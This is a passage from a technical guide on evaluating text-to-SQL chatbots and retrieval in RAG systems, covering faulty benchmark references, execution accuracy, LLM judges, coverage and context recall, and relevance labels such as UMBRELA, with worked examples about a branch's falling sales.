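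Still, there is good evidence that CHESS had lost points unfairly. On 12 questions, it went from wrong to right when only the reference query was corrected, and on 11 of those, its original query already agreed with the corrected reference. A weaker system, SFT CodeS-15B, did worse after the corrections. On two questions, neither its query nor the original reference removed duplicates before counting, so the old test had marked its wrong answers correct.

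Zhou and colleagues estimate that, with this many errors, a gap of up to 5.09 points between two systems on BIRD's development set may not reflect a real difference. By their calculation, the scores can't reliably distinguish the top system from the next 20.

A team with its own test set can find suspicious references with little effort by looking for questions where several systems agree with each other and disagree with the reference. Klopfenstein and colleagues found 36 questions on which all ten systems had passed the ordinary test with queries that were not equivalent to the reference. The reference was faulty in 31 of these, the question was ambiguous in three, and the systems were wrong in two. Zhou and colleagues automated the idea. Four language models from different developers each write a query, and a program learns which model to trust for each kind of query. The program's F1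 for finding faulty references was 0.92 on 298 hand-checked questions, but a simple majority vote of the four models got 0.89, so I would start with the vote.

### Correct answers marked wrong

Extra columns, row order and formatting all cause false mismatches. Jin and Zhu found seven Spider 2.0 questions for which the grader accepts a result only if the query removes all quotation marks from the text. This requirement isn't in the questions, so a chatbot would have to guess it.

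*An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026) gives an idea of how common such cases are. Two chatbots produced 3,840 answers about a database of crimes in Chicago, and 73.5 percent matched the reference exactly. An LLM judge examined 676 results that had not matched and accepted 459 of them, or 12 percent of all answers. The differences it accepted included an extra supporting column, a different row order, and weekday names where the reference had numbers from 0 to 6. Nobody checked these decisions by hand, so the true share of false mismatches could be well below 12 percent. Such a judge can be accurate, though. In *AgentNLQ* (2026), GPT-4o graded results against a reference and agreed with human graders more than 97 percent of the time.

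An LLM judge can also compare the two queries themselves. Zeng and colleagues distinguish two standards. Queries are semantically equivalent if they return the same result on every possible database with those tables. They are weakly equivalent if they will most likely return the same result on the data in actual use, or if a trivial edit would make them equivalent. The weak standard suits a business chatbot, where rejecting a useful answer often does more harm than accepting one with a minor flaw, but it's hard to apply consistently. The same model can judge the same pair differently the next time, or when the instructions change slightly, so Zeng and colleagues run the judge several times on each pair.

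### Queries that call a language model

Some databases now have AI operators, functions in a query that run a language model on each row. A query can, for example, count the film reviews that a language model considers positive. *The Stochastic Shift* (Alrashed, Özcan and colleagues, 2026) gives a case where the reference query counts 9 positive reviews of one film. A chatbot's query, with a slightly differently worded prompt, counts 11, including the same 9. Both queries are fair translations of the user's question, and the other two reviews are presumably borderline. The chatbot's query still scores 0 on execution accuracy because its count differs from the reference.

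In one study, a Gemini model wrote queries for questions about text, images and audio, on Google's BigQuery and on the research system ThalamusDB. The researchers judged each query by hand and compared their verdicts with execution accuracy. The two agreed in 52.8 percent of cases on BigQuery and 26.7 percent on ThalamusDB. These percentages are consistent with totals of only 36 and 15 queries, so the second would mean 4 out of 15. On BigQuery, execution accuracy accepted 9 of the 25 valid queries and rejected 10 of the 11 flawed ones. Because about 70 percent of the BigQuery queries and 80 percent of the ThalamusDB queries were valid, a grader that accepted every query would have agreed with the researchers more often on both platforms.

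Execution accuracy also produced a false match here. A query that should have removed duplicates but didn't still passed, because the test data had none. Testing on more databases would catch that error, but it would also fail more valid queries, because borderline rows would have to be classified the same way every time. A formal checker can't help either, because a language model's answers can't be specified formally in advance.

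Alrashed and colleagues tested LLM judges of query equivalence on the same queries. With one prompt, the judge had to imagine a small database on which the two queries would return different results. It rejected every flawed query but also about a third of the valid ones, and it agreed with the humans in 77.8 percent of cases on BigQuery and 73.3 percent on ThalamusDB. With another prompt, the judge explained each query and compared their purposes, and agreement was 80.6 percent on BigQuery and 86.7 percent on ThalamusDB.

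Their own method splits each query into its ordinary part and its AI part, runs the whole query and each part separately, and has a judge rate the similarity of each from 1 to 5. A query passes if its overall rating is above 3. The method agreed with the humans on 35 of 36 queries and 14 of 15. This is promising, but the test was small, and the same Gemini model wrote, split and judged the queries.

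When such a query returns rows instead of a count, the partial scores for result sets are a simpler option. If both queries in the film example had listed the reviews, the chatbot would have had a precision of 9/11, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.90, which describes its result much better than a score of 0.

### Questions with several right answers

Ambiguous questions have more than one correct result even in an ordinary database. *PRACTIQ* (Dong, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) collects typical cases. "The maximum capacity of all stadiums" could mean standing or seating capacity. "The Chemistry teacher" could teach organic or physical chemistry. A question about "underage" patients doesn't specify an age. Jin and Zhu found an ambiguous question or an unclear output format in 78 of their 498 BIRD examples and 18 of their 121 Spider 2.0 examples, about 15 percent of each.

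The meaning of a follow-up question depends on the earlier conversation. Suppose a user asks the branch chatbot which branches sold more than 50 in March, and then "And in February?" The right result is now A, B, C, E and F, the same rows that were wrong for the first question. If the next question is "And more than 55?", it isn't clear whether the user means February or both months. A reference query for a follow-up is therefore valid only for a particular conversation. If the test replays a scripted conversation, it grades the chatbot's answers to follow-ups on earlier replies that the chatbot may never have given. BIRD and Spider consist of single questions, so the audits above give no error rate for follow-ups.

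Accepting several reference queries helps here too. *NL2SQLBench* (2026) recommends this, and also having people review queries that ran but failed the comparison, because these often expose errors in the references. But a test that accepts both standing and seating capacity also credits a chatbot that picked one at random, even when the user wanted the other. Dong and colleagues suggest that a chatbot can sometimes return both columns, which serves either user, but it will pass only if the comparison accepts extra columns.

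A chatbot can also ask the user what they meant, and *ABISS* tests this with a simulated user. Each ambiguous question has two possible meanings, and a group of language models plays a user who intends one of them. The chatbot may ask up to three clarifying questions before it writes its query, and the grader compares the result with the reference for the intended meaning.

On ambiguous questions from a set built on BIRD's databases, execution accuracy across ten models was 20.3 percent when they had to answer immediately, 64.6 percent when they could ask for clarification, and 72.4 percent when they knew the intended meaning in advance. The first number is low partly because each question appears once with each of its two meanings, so a model that doesn't ask can usually be right for only one of them.

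In all three runs, the models received a label saying what kind of question it was, which no real user would provide. When they had to classify questions themselves, accuracy with clarifying questions fell to 53.7 percent. They mistook about half of the ambiguous questions for clear ones, and asked for clarification in only 15 percent of those conversations. Real users may also be less helpful than simulated ones, who always know what they want. The references are imperfect here too, as two experts judged 83.1 percent of a sample to be correct.

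### Checking answers in live use

Questions from real users come with no reference query, but a grader can still check whether the chatbot's query matches what the user asked for. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (Arif and Singh, 2026) proposes a method that works with any chatbot that writes SQL. It needs no access to the database and never runs the query.

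A language model reads the user's question, the chatbot's expanded version of it, and the query. From the question it lists the requested outputs, calculations, filters and groupings, and it makes the same kind of list from the query. It then compares the lists and gives a verdict with a confidence between 0 and 1. The score is

score = (F + V + L) / 10 × 100 × C

F is 5 if the query applies exactly the requested filters, 4 if it applies them all and adds others, 3 if it applies only some and 0 if it applies none. V is 5 for "Correct", 3 for "Likely Correct", 2 for "Potentially Incorrect" and 0 for "Incorrect". L adds back 1 point if the extra filters are on a list of harmless defaults, such as leaving out deleted records. C is 1 if confidence is at least 0.85, 0.8 if it is at least 0.65, and 0.5 otherwise.

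In the branch example, the query has the right threshold but the wrong month, so F is 3. If the judge is confident that the query is incorrect, the score is 30, and Arif and Singh recommend immediate review for anything below 50. The method would catch this error without examining any rows. It would miss errors visible only in the data, such as a "sales" column that leaves out online orders, because it assumes that tables and columns contain what their names suggest. The score also can't distinguish a query that the judge considers correct, but with low confidence, from one that has the right filters but that the judge is sure is wrong, since both get 50.

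Arif and Singh report average scores of 87.4, 82.1 and 91.3 for three chatbots. They tuned the confidence thresholds on answers that developers had assessed, but don't report how often the scores agree with human verdicts. Without that, we can't tell whether the chatbot that scored 91.3 writes better queries than the one that scored 82.1.

An LLM judge's agreement with human verdicts can be very low. Liu, Wu and Fang tested a judge already used in a company's pipeline for questions about telecom customers. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was given the question, the query, the database structure and the first ten rows of the result, but no reference. They measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.42 on 200 random questions and 0.04 on 234 questions drawn mostly from those the judge had flagged. In the second set, the judge rejected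 77.1 percent of the queries that humans considered correct.

Most of the wrongful rejections had the same cause. The database grades customers' income with letters that include E and z. When these appeared in the result, the judge treated only A to D as valid and faulted the query for including the rest. Hiding the rows raised kappa on the flagged set from 0.04 to 0.37, but the judge then accepted 60 percent of the bad queries. Replacing the model worked better. Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Opus 4.7 reached kappas of 0.94 and 0.93 on the random questions, and 0.72 and 0.71 on the flagged ones. When three strong judges had to agree and people handled the remaining tenth of cases, kappa on the automatic decisions was 0.79.

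Another check that needs no reference is to compare the results of queries from several models, but the models' errors are not independent. In *ABISS*, when at least five of the ten models leaned towards one reading of an ambiguous question without asking, 94 percent of them chose the same one. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they understood what the user meant.

*LEXARA-RF* (Palani and Setlur, 2026) introduces 13 checks for chatbots that return a chart with a short explanation. The checks use only the question, the data, the reply and the earlier conversation. One reruns the calculations behind the chart on the original data. It would find nothing wrong in the branch example, because the chart would show February's sales accurately. Another check, which scores the filters, is more useful. It starts from the percentage of requested filters that are present, then subtracts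 25 points for each missing filter and 15 for each one that nobody requested. In the example, the threshold is right, March is missing and February has been added, so the score is 50 − 25 − 15 = 10. But the check matches filters by similarity of meaning, so it might accept "February" as close enough to "March".

Palani and Setlur tested the checks on 120 replies that two experts had rated. The median rank correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.60. Correlations were 0.68 to 0.74 for the checks that the program computes from the data, such as those on values, filters and sorting, and 0.42 to 0.52 for an LLM judge's ratings of insight and coherence. BLEU and ROUGE-L had correlations of only 0.18 and 0.24.

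On 11 of the 13 checks, versions that don't use a reference showed no significant difference from versions that do, although a reliable test would need an estimated 400 replies rather than the 120 used. Among 36 replies on which the two versions disagreed strongly, 44 percent were valid alternatives to the reference and only 24 percent contained a real error.

The checks can also show what went wrong. In one conversation, the chatbot forgot a year that the user had set in the previous turn, and the filter score dropped sharply while the others stayed near normal. Vaguer failures, such as an unstated assumption, lowered several scores at once. Palani and Setlur suggest letting the data-based checks block replies automatically and leaving judgments about insight and coherence to people. All 13 checks take about 18 seconds per reply, so a busy service would probably run the full set on only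 a sample of replies.

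## Looking for the reference answer inside the retrieved passages

Suppose a user asks the branch chatbot why branch F sold only 30 thousand in March, after 53 thousand in February. The explanation is somewhere in the company's notices and newsletters. No database query returns exactly the documents that contain it, so the grader has no result set to compare with. The grader can still specify in advance what the retrieved text should contain, such as a particular passage, the facts in a reference answer, or the answers to a list of smaller questions.

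### Writing questions from known passages

The cheapest test starts with the passage and works backwards:

1. Pick a passage from the collection.
2. Have a language model write a question that the passage answers.
3. Give the question to the retriever.
4. Check whether the original passage is among the first k results.

Hit@k is the share of questions that pass, usually with k at 5 or 10:

Hit@k = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[rankᵢ ≤ k]

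Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is a finer score that averages 1/rankᵢ over the N questions, where rankᵢ is the position of question i's source passage in the results. A source in first place counts 1, and one in fourth place counts 1/4.

Nobody has to label anything, but the test treats one passage as right and all others as wrong. For example, the model might read the notice about branch F's closure and write "What flooded branch F?" A staff newsletter that mentions the burst pipe answers the question just as well, but a retriever that returns the newsletter and not the notice scores 0. The more information is repeated across a collection, the more Hit@k understates how often the generator receives a passage that answers the question.

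Reused wording also pushes the score up. A model that has just read a passage tends to repeat its words when writing a question, which makes the passage easy to find. *OBLIQ-IR* (2026) describes a retriever trained on questions written by a model that was told to avoid names and rare words from the source. The researchers then measured the Jaccard overlap between each question and its source, which is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. On three of four tasks, the overlap was about the same as for the benchmark's own questions. On the fourth, about the US Congress, the generated questions still overlapped considerably more with their sources. The same check can be run on a test set in minutes.

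*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) uses a chatbot for students at a faculty of the Warsaw University of Technology to compare generated questions with real ones. Google's Gemini Notebook generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's pages and documents, and students supplied 322 in a survey. Two people who knew the site could match 165 of the students' questions to a single page.

| Retriever | Hit@5, generated questions | Hit@5, students' questions | Seconds per question |
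|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings (ChromaDB) | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.33 |
| Embeddings (Qdrant) | 0.849 | 0.545 | 1.57 |
| Embeddings plus keywords (Qdrant) | 0.896 | 0.527 | 2.70 |

The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, while the students' averaged 6.8 and included some as short as "Timetable?" Longer questions give keyword search more words to match, so the generated set favours the slowest retriever, which uses it. It is safer to say that this retriever's lead disappears on the students' questions than to conclude, as Kucia and Gawlik do, that the ranking inverts. The scores of 0.545 and 0.527 differ by only three questions, 90 against 87.

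Even the students' scores are hard to interpret. A quarter of their 165 questions concerned the academic calendar, and the three most requested pages accounted for 44 percent. A program that always returned the five most requested pages would score 0.545, as much as the best retriever. The other 157 questions had no single matching page because they needed live data or personal details or were too vague. A generated set has no such questions, since every question in it comes from a page. The students may also have typed less in a survey than they would in a chat. Still, the advice to collect 50 to 100 real questions before launch seems worth the effort.

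### Searching the passages for the answer

A grader with a reference answer doesn't need to know which passage it came from. The simplest program looks for the answer as a string of text, and a question passes if any of the first k passages contains it:

answer hit rate = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[at least one of the first k passages for question i contains answer i]

This gives the newsletter and the closure notice equal credit for "burst pipe", but it makes other mistakes. If the question is when branch F reopened and the answer is "20 March", a passage with "the 20th of March" fails unless the program converts dates to one format. An advert for a spring sale starting on 20 March passes, and so does a memo saying that the branch will not reopen on 20 March.

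Counting shared words, rather than looking for an exact string, still doesn't reliably show whether a passage supports an answer. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports the Jaccard overlap between scientific claims and their evidence in the SciFact test set. It was 0.064 for evidence that supports the claim and 0.055 for evidence that refutes it, because both kinds of passage discuss the same subject. The researchers also used a keyword search to find the passage behind each of 1,375 answers. In the half of the answers that shared the most words with their passage, the search ranked the right passage first 88.6 percent of the time, as often as a language model did. In the other half, it did so 49.4 percent of the time, against 63.5 percent for the model. Word matching is therefore reasonable for answers that are names or numbers, but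 poor for explanations.

Context recall uses a language model instead of a string search to check the retrieved passages for each fact in the reference answer. For example, the reference answer to the question about branch F is "A burst pipe flooded the shop. It closed on 6 March and reopened on 20 March, and branch A took over its online orders."

1. Split the reference answer into separate statements. Here there are four: the pipe, the closing date, the reopening date and the online orders.
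2. Give a language model all the retrieved passages together, and ask for each statement whether they support it.
3. Divide the number of supported statements by the number of statements.

Suppose the retriever fetched three passages. The closure notice mentions the pipe and 6 March, the newsletter also mentions the pipe, and the reopening notice gives 20 March. None covers what happened to the online orders. The passages contain three of the four facts in the reference answer, so context recall is 3/4, or 0.75.

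The score depends on how the model splits the answer into statements. If it puts both dates into one statement, the passages support two of the three statements, so the score drops to 0.67 even though the passages haven't changed.

Context recall also ignores how much useless text came along. Its usual companion is context precision, which Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ragR*, compute from a judgment of each passage as useful (v = 1) or not (v = 0):

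context precision = Σₖ vₖPₖ / Σₖ vₖ

Pₖ is the share of useful passages among the first k. If all three branch F passages count as useful, the score is 1, even though one repeats another and a fact is missing. If the model marks the newsletter as not useful, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. Adding fifty irrelevant passages to the end of the list would leave it at 0.83, because the formula uses only the positions of the useful passages. The name is misleading because the score measures ranking, not the share of retrieved text that is useful.

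Rehman and colleagues tried both scores on 90 questions about an anatomy textbook, a UNESCO policy brief and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. GPT-4o-mini agreed with two human annotators on 82 to 99 percent of the reference statements, but the humans considered nearly all of them supported, so this hardly tests whether the model notices a missing fact. Each of the 30 *Alice* questions had one reference statement, so context recall had to be 0 or 1. A test can give partial scores only if its reference answers contain several facts.

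### Grading passages like an exam

Breaking a question into small facts is older than language models. *CoverageBench* (2026) traces the idea to the question-answering track of TREC, a long-running series of public search evaluations, where each question came with a list of facts, called nuggets, that a correct answer should contain.

Farzi and Dietz (2024), in *Pencils Down! Automatic Rubric-based Evaluation of Retrieve/Generate Systems*, turn the facts into exam questions. For each user question, a language model (GPT-3.5 in their experiments) writes a bank of exam questions, which people can then revise. A second model grades how well each passage answers each exam question, from 0 (no answer) to 5 (complete and accurate). An earlier version, EXAM, used human-written multiple-choice questions.

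For branch F, the reopening notice might earn 2 points for a hint, because it mentions that online orders are "back to normal".

| Test question | Closure notice | Newsletter | Reopening notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened to the shop? | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| When did it close? | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| When did it reopen? | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Who handled its online orders? | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Farzi and Dietz take the best grade in each column as the passage's relevance label, so the passages get 5, 4 and 5, and then compute an ordinary ranking score such as nDCG. This can go wrong when a passage answers a side question very well. In their example, the user asks when rock'n'roll began. A dictionary-style passage that calls Elvis Presley the king of rock and roll gets the highest label, and a passage that argues for 1951 or 1952 gets a lower one.

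Coverage is calculated from the rows of the same table. It is the share of test questions whose best grade reaches a threshold, usually 3. The best grades are 5, 5, 5 and 2, so coverage is 3/4. Only the rows show that the online orders are missing.

Coverage and context recall agree here, but they can differ because context recall considers all the passages together, while coverage takes the best single passage for each question. If one notice listed the closing date and another listed two weeks of repairs, the reopening date could be found only by combining them.

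With the exam, the model can grade passages that nobody has seen before, so a new retriever's passages don't count as wrong merely because they lack stored relevance labels. If a passage contains an important fact that the bank left out, someone can add a question and regrade everything. A bank that a model writes from the user's question alone will probably have gaps, however, because no model could guess that branch A took over the online orders. A question about that has to come from a reference answer or from a person who knows the company.

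### How well coverage predicts the final answer

*Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG* (Ju, Verberne and colleagues, 2025) introduces CRUX, a test of whether the coverage of the retrieved passages predicts the quality of a long answer. CRUX uses human-written summaries, each based on several news articles, as the ideal answers. Llama-3.1-70B wrote an open-ended request and a list of sub-questions from each summary, and split the articles into self-contained passages.

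A language model graded every passage from the source articles on every sub-question, and the team dropped sub-questions that no passage could answer. To build a small ideal set for each request, a program then picked the passages that answered the most sub-questions, one at a time, until no other passage added anything. CRUX has 100 requests from the Multi-News collection of summaries and 50 from the DUC collection, and the retriever searches about 500,000 passages.

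If Z is the set of retrieved passages and Q the list of sub-questions, then

Cov(Z) = (number of questions in Q for which the best grade in Z is at least 3) / |Q|

Ranked coverage, or α-nDCG, also accounts for order and repetition. A passage gets 1 for each sub-question it is the first to answer, and (1 − α)ᶜ for each one that c earlier passages already answer. The rest of the calculation is the same as for ordinary nDCG. With α at 0.5, the branch F passages get 2, 0.5 and 1, which add up to 2.82 after the discount for position. An ideal list with a third passage about the online orders would get 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 3.13 after the same discount, so the score is 2.82 / 3.13 = 0.90.

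A third score, density, divides the retrieved passages' coverage per token by that of the ideal set and takes the square root. If the three passages have 600 tokens and the ideal set has 400, density is the square root of (0.75/600)/(1/400), or 0.71.

Ju and colleagues ran 21 retrieval set-ups, had a small Llama model write a long answer from each set of passages, and computed coverage for both the passages and the answers. Kendall's tau between passage coverage and answer coverage was 0.68 on DUC and 0.84 on Multi-News. In a separate comparison on DUC, they drew 48 sets of ten passages at random from the retrievers' top 50. Kendall's tau with answer coverage was again 0.68 for passage coverage, compared with 0.67 for ranked coverage, 0.58 for recall, and 0.56 for both nDCG and mean average precision (another ranking score).

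That looks like a clear win for coverage, but it depends on how many passages the generator receives. These are the taus with answer coverage when the number of passages varies:

| Collection | Passages given to the generator | Coverage | Ranked coverage | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUC | As many as in the ideal set | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| DUC | 10 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| DUC | 20 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
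| Multi-News | As many as in the ideal set | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Multi-News | 10 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Multi-News | 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

With 10 or 20 passages, as many chatbots use, plain coverage was no better than nDCG. Ranked coverage was never worse than nDCG, so it is the safer choice. The comparison slightly favours coverage because the passage score and the answer score are based on the same questions and grading scale.

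On DUC, answers written without retrieval covered 26.7 percent of the sub-questions, and the best retriever raised this to 44.6 percent. Ideal passages, which answer every sub-question, raised it only to 64.6 percent. The generator can therefore omit about a third of the content even when retrieval is perfect by this measure.

In *Beyond Relevance*, Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with facts listed by TREC's human assessors. They combined 15 retrieval set-ups with up to four ways of writing the answer, and used Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two scores follow a straight line. On 19 requests for detailed reports, ranked coverage correlated at 0.26 to 0.56 with the share of facts in the answer, and ordinary nDCG at −0.02 to 0.14. On 55 shorter questions the gap was small, with ranked coverage at 0.32 to 0.44 and nDCG at 0.29 to 0.35, presumably because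 one good document is often enough to answer them.

Those figures compare individual requests. Someone choosing a retriever cares more about averages over all requests, where the advantage was less consistent. For a system that searches once and writes its report, the correlation was 0.81 for ranked coverage and 0.85 for ordinary nDCG. For a system that reads the results, looks for gaps and searches again, it was only 0.29 and 0.23. Samuel and colleagues scored each retriever on the original request, but such a system writes its answer largely from the results of its later searches. If the chatbot works like that, it makes more sense to score everything it fetched in all its searches.

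### Evidence in long conversations

Some chatbots retrieve from earlier conversations instead of documents. The right item is then one or more messages among thousands, and later messages often change their meaning.

In *Temporal Evidence Forests for Long-Horizon Multi-Party Conversational Memory*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2026) identified the right messages by working back from the reference answer. Their test, GroupMemBench, has 120,000 group-chat messages and 745 questions, and they used the 606 questions that have an answer in the chat. For each question, they used the reference answer to search the original conversation, and a language model kept only messages that directly establish part of that answer. People checked the uncertain cases. If a question needs two messages, such as one that identifies a project and one that gives its deadline, each counts as a separate unit of evidence.

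They also listed other messages that establish the same fact on their own, and any of these counts as a hit:

evidence recall = (units for which the retriever found the original message or a listed alternative) / (all units)

In the branch F example, this would give credit for the newsletter. It is a good fix for the one-right-passage problem, but it requires some manual checking. It can still miss a message worded nothing like the reference answer, because the search for evidence starts from the answer's wording.

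When retrieving 36 messages, a keyword search found 56.6 percent of the units and the best competing memory system found 61.5 percent. The team's system found 72.8 percent. It also searches the periods around its first results and can return more than 36 messages, but a version limited to exactly 36 found 72.3 percent.

As with missing database tables, good recall doesn't mean the chatbot has enough to answer. Liu, Yuan and colleagues therefore add Sufficiency@10 in *Event-Centric Memory with Query-Aware Graph Augmentation for Long-Term Conversational Agents* (2026). A language model looks at the ten retrieved items together and gives 1 if they support the answer and 0 if they don't. For branch F, the score depends on how the question is read. The pipe alone might be enough to answer "why did sales fall?", but a manager who wants a full explanation needs all four facts.

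They tested eight systems on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long dialogues. Four of them show the pattern, with all figures in percent:

| System | Recall@10 | Sufficiency@10 | nDCG@10 | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 90.3 | 96.7 | 68.2 | 57.9 |
| EMem-G | 78.6 | 80.4 | 26.8 | 62.5 |
| LiCoMemory | 81.5 | 85.0 | 47.5 | 74.5 |
| QGMem (their own) | 89.1 | 97.1 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

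Plain RAG and QGMem retrieved enough to answer the question equally often, yet their shares of correct answers differ by 25 points. LiCoMemory retrieved enough less often than plain RAG and still answered far more questions correctly. The length of the retrieved text is one likely reason. Plain RAG gave the generator about 3,200 tokens per question, compared with about 600 for QGMem and about 390 for LiCoMemory. Across all eight systems, Kendall's tau with the share of correct answers is 0.43 for sufficiency, 0.29 for recall and 0.21 for nDCG. Sufficiency had the highest correlation, but it would still have been a poor way to pick the best system below QGMem. It is more useful for single questions, where a 0 means that the generator had little chance of answering correctly.

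### When the reference answer goes out of date

A reference answer reflects the documents as they were when it was written. If the company postpones branch F's reopening from 20 March to 27 March, a retriever that finds the new notice loses a point because the passage lacks "20 March", while one that returns only the old notice keeps the point. The test then favours the worse retriever. Britain's revised GDP figures for 1973 would cause the same problem, as would a student chatbot's exam dates, which change every term.

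Guo and colleagues tested a related failure on 107 questions about facts that change. They planted one to three revisions near the original message, then a message that cancelled the revisions and restored the original state, so the reference answer stayed valid. They counted how often a system retrieved the whole chain and how often it retrieved a revision without the cancellation. A generator that receives a revision without the cancellation is likely to give the outdated answer, even if the system also retrieved the original message and so has perfect ordinary recall. When the average chain grew from two to three planted messages, the accuracy of their own system fell from 47.7 to 38.3 percent.

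Storing the supporting passages and their dates with each reference answer makes outdated answers easier to find, because a program can flag an answer whenever one of its passages changes. The program won't detect a new document that contradicts the old one, so someone still needs to review questions about prices, deadlines and staff regularly. Questions generated from passages are easier to keep current, since the model can write a new one each time a passage changes.

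## Relevance labels made by language models and other search systems

Reference answers take work to write and go out of date. Without them, an LLM judge can still grade the relevance of anything a retriever returns, even for questions users have just asked. Its grades then replace manual relevance labels when calculating precision or nDCG.

### How the judge grades a passage

The standard example is UMBRELA, an open-source program that Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *UMBRELA*, built to reproduce a method from Microsoft's search engine Bing. It gives a language model (GPT-4o in their tests) the question, one passage and a scale:

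- 0: the passage has nothing to do with the question.
- 1: it seems related but doesn't answer the question.
- 2: it has some answer, but the answer is unclear or buried in other text.
- 3: it is entirely about the question and contains the exact answer.

The prompt tells the model to consider the intent behind the search, then how well the passage matches that intent and how trustworthy the passage is. It includes no graded examples. The model returns one whole number without an explanation.

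For the question about branch F's low sales, the closure notice would probably get a grade of 3. The newsletter, which mentions the burst pipe among other staff news, would probably get 2. The reopening notice gives a date but no reason, so it might get 1. Suppose the retriever returned the newsletter first, then the reopening notice, then the closure notice. If grades of 2 and above count as relevant, precision is 2/3. The grades 2, 1 and 3 add up to 4.13 after each is discounted for its position. The same passages in the best order would give 4.76, so nDCG is 4.13/4.76, or 0.87.

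That 0.87 is too high if the judge graded only these three passages and the company has another relevant one. For example, if the company also has a memo about branch A taking over branch F's online orders, and the judge would give it a 2, the best possible three passages have grades 3, 2 and 2. Their discounted sum is 5.26, so nDCG falls to 0.79. Graders therefore usually pool the top results of several retrievers and grade all of them, although a passage that no retriever found still can't affect the score.

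Long requests need a different scale. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation in which each request was two or three sentences long. Language models split each request into parts, and people reviewed the list of parts. A passage got 2 if it covered one part in detail, 3 for two or three parts and 4 for four or more. Five models graded the passages on this scale, with instructions to subtract one point for some irrelevant text and two for a lot.

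### Scores for a set of passages

nDCG rewards a good order because people read search results from the top. A generator receives all the passages in one prompt, so Dallaire (2025), in *Practical RAG Evaluation*, argues that the main score should ignore order. His judge grades passages from 1 to 5, and precision is the share of the K retrieved passages with a 4 or 5.

He also proposes a score that gives more weight to the passages that settle the question. A grade 5 passage has a weight of 1. A grade 4 passage has a weight of 0.5 times the number of 5s in the pool divided by the number of 4s, up to 1. Grade 3 passages follow the same formula with 0.1 instead of 0.5 and a maximum of 0.25, and lower grades have a weight of 0. The score is the total weight of the retrieved passages divided by the highest total that any K passages from the pool could reach.

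If the pool has two 5s and four 4s, each 4 counts 0.5 × 2/4 = 0.25. A retriever that returns one 5 and two 4s gets 1.5, and the best possible three passages get 2.25, so the score is 0.67. Precision is 1 because all three passages are good, so it doesn't show that the retriever missed one of the two 5s. A flaw in the weights is that a 4 counts as much as a 5 when the pool has twice as many 5s as 4s.

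Unlike context recall, both scores treat each passage separately, so the newsletter gets full credit for repeating information already in the closure notice.

### Letting other search systems vote

The idea of ranking search systems without human labels is older than language models. In *Ranking Retrieval Systems without Relevance Judgments* (2001), Soboroff, Nicholas and Cahan pooled the top results of all the systems in a test, drew documents from the pool at random and treated them as relevant. Documents returned by many systems appeared in the pool many times, so they were more likely to be drawn. The resulting ranking resembled the official one but placed the best systems too low.

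Labelling passages by a vote among retrievers measures how similar each system is to the others. Similarity is a fair stand-in for quality among weak and average systems, but using it penalises a system that alone finds the right passage. For example, five retrievers might each return three passages for the branch F question. Four of them return the closure notice, the newsletter and an irrelevant delivery rota. The fifth returns the closure notice, the newsletter and the memo about online orders. If a passage counts as relevant when at least three retrievers return it, the rota is labelled relevant and the memo is not, so the four retrievers get a precision of 1 and the fifth gets 2/3. With correct labels, the four would get 2/3 and the fifth would get 1.

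*Adapting Standard Retrieval Benchmarks to Evaluate Generated Answers* (2024) applies a similar idea to the reply. One of its two methods takes the top passages from a varied set of search systems, assumes that they are relevant, and measures how close the embedding of the chatbot's answer is to theirs. Like voting, this favours answers that resemble what most systems find. Embeddings also usually place statements such as "reopened on 20 March" and "reopened on 27 March" very close together.

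An LLM judge can give the memo a 2 even if only one retriever found it. That is its main advantage over voting.

### Agreeing on passages and agreeing on systems

A judge can agree with people about whether individual passages are relevant, or about which retrievers are better. Someone choosing a retriever only needs the judge to rank retrievers as people do, but investigating a failed question requires correct labels on the passages retrieved for it.

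Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues used UMBRELA to regrade passages from five years of TREC tests, 2019 to 2023. Cohen's kappa between UMBRELA and the human assessors was only 0.31 to 0.37 on the four grades, and 0.42 to 0.50 when passages were split into relevant and not relevant. UMBRELA gave a 2 to about 30 percent of the passages that people had given a 2. Yet the two sets of labels produced similar rankings of the systems that had entered those tests, with a Kendall's tau of 0.87 to 0.94.

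GPT-4o could have seen those older labels in its training data. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) reduced that risk by using new questions taken from Bing's logs just before the 2024 test. It compared UMBRELA with assessors from NIST, the US standards agency that runs TREC, on 27 questions and 77 sets of results from 19 teams. For nDCG over the top 20 passages, tau between the two rankings of systems was 0.89 when they averaged each system's score over all the questions, but 0.55 when they computed tau for each question and then averaged. With only nine questions, the average tau between the overall rankings fell to 0.77.

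Averaging helps because many of the judge's errors affect all systems alike. UMBRELA is more lenient than the NIST assessors. It gave a 3 to 384 passages that the assessors gave a 2, while both gave a 3 to only 263 passages. If this leniency is the same for every system, it raises all their scores without changing their ranking.

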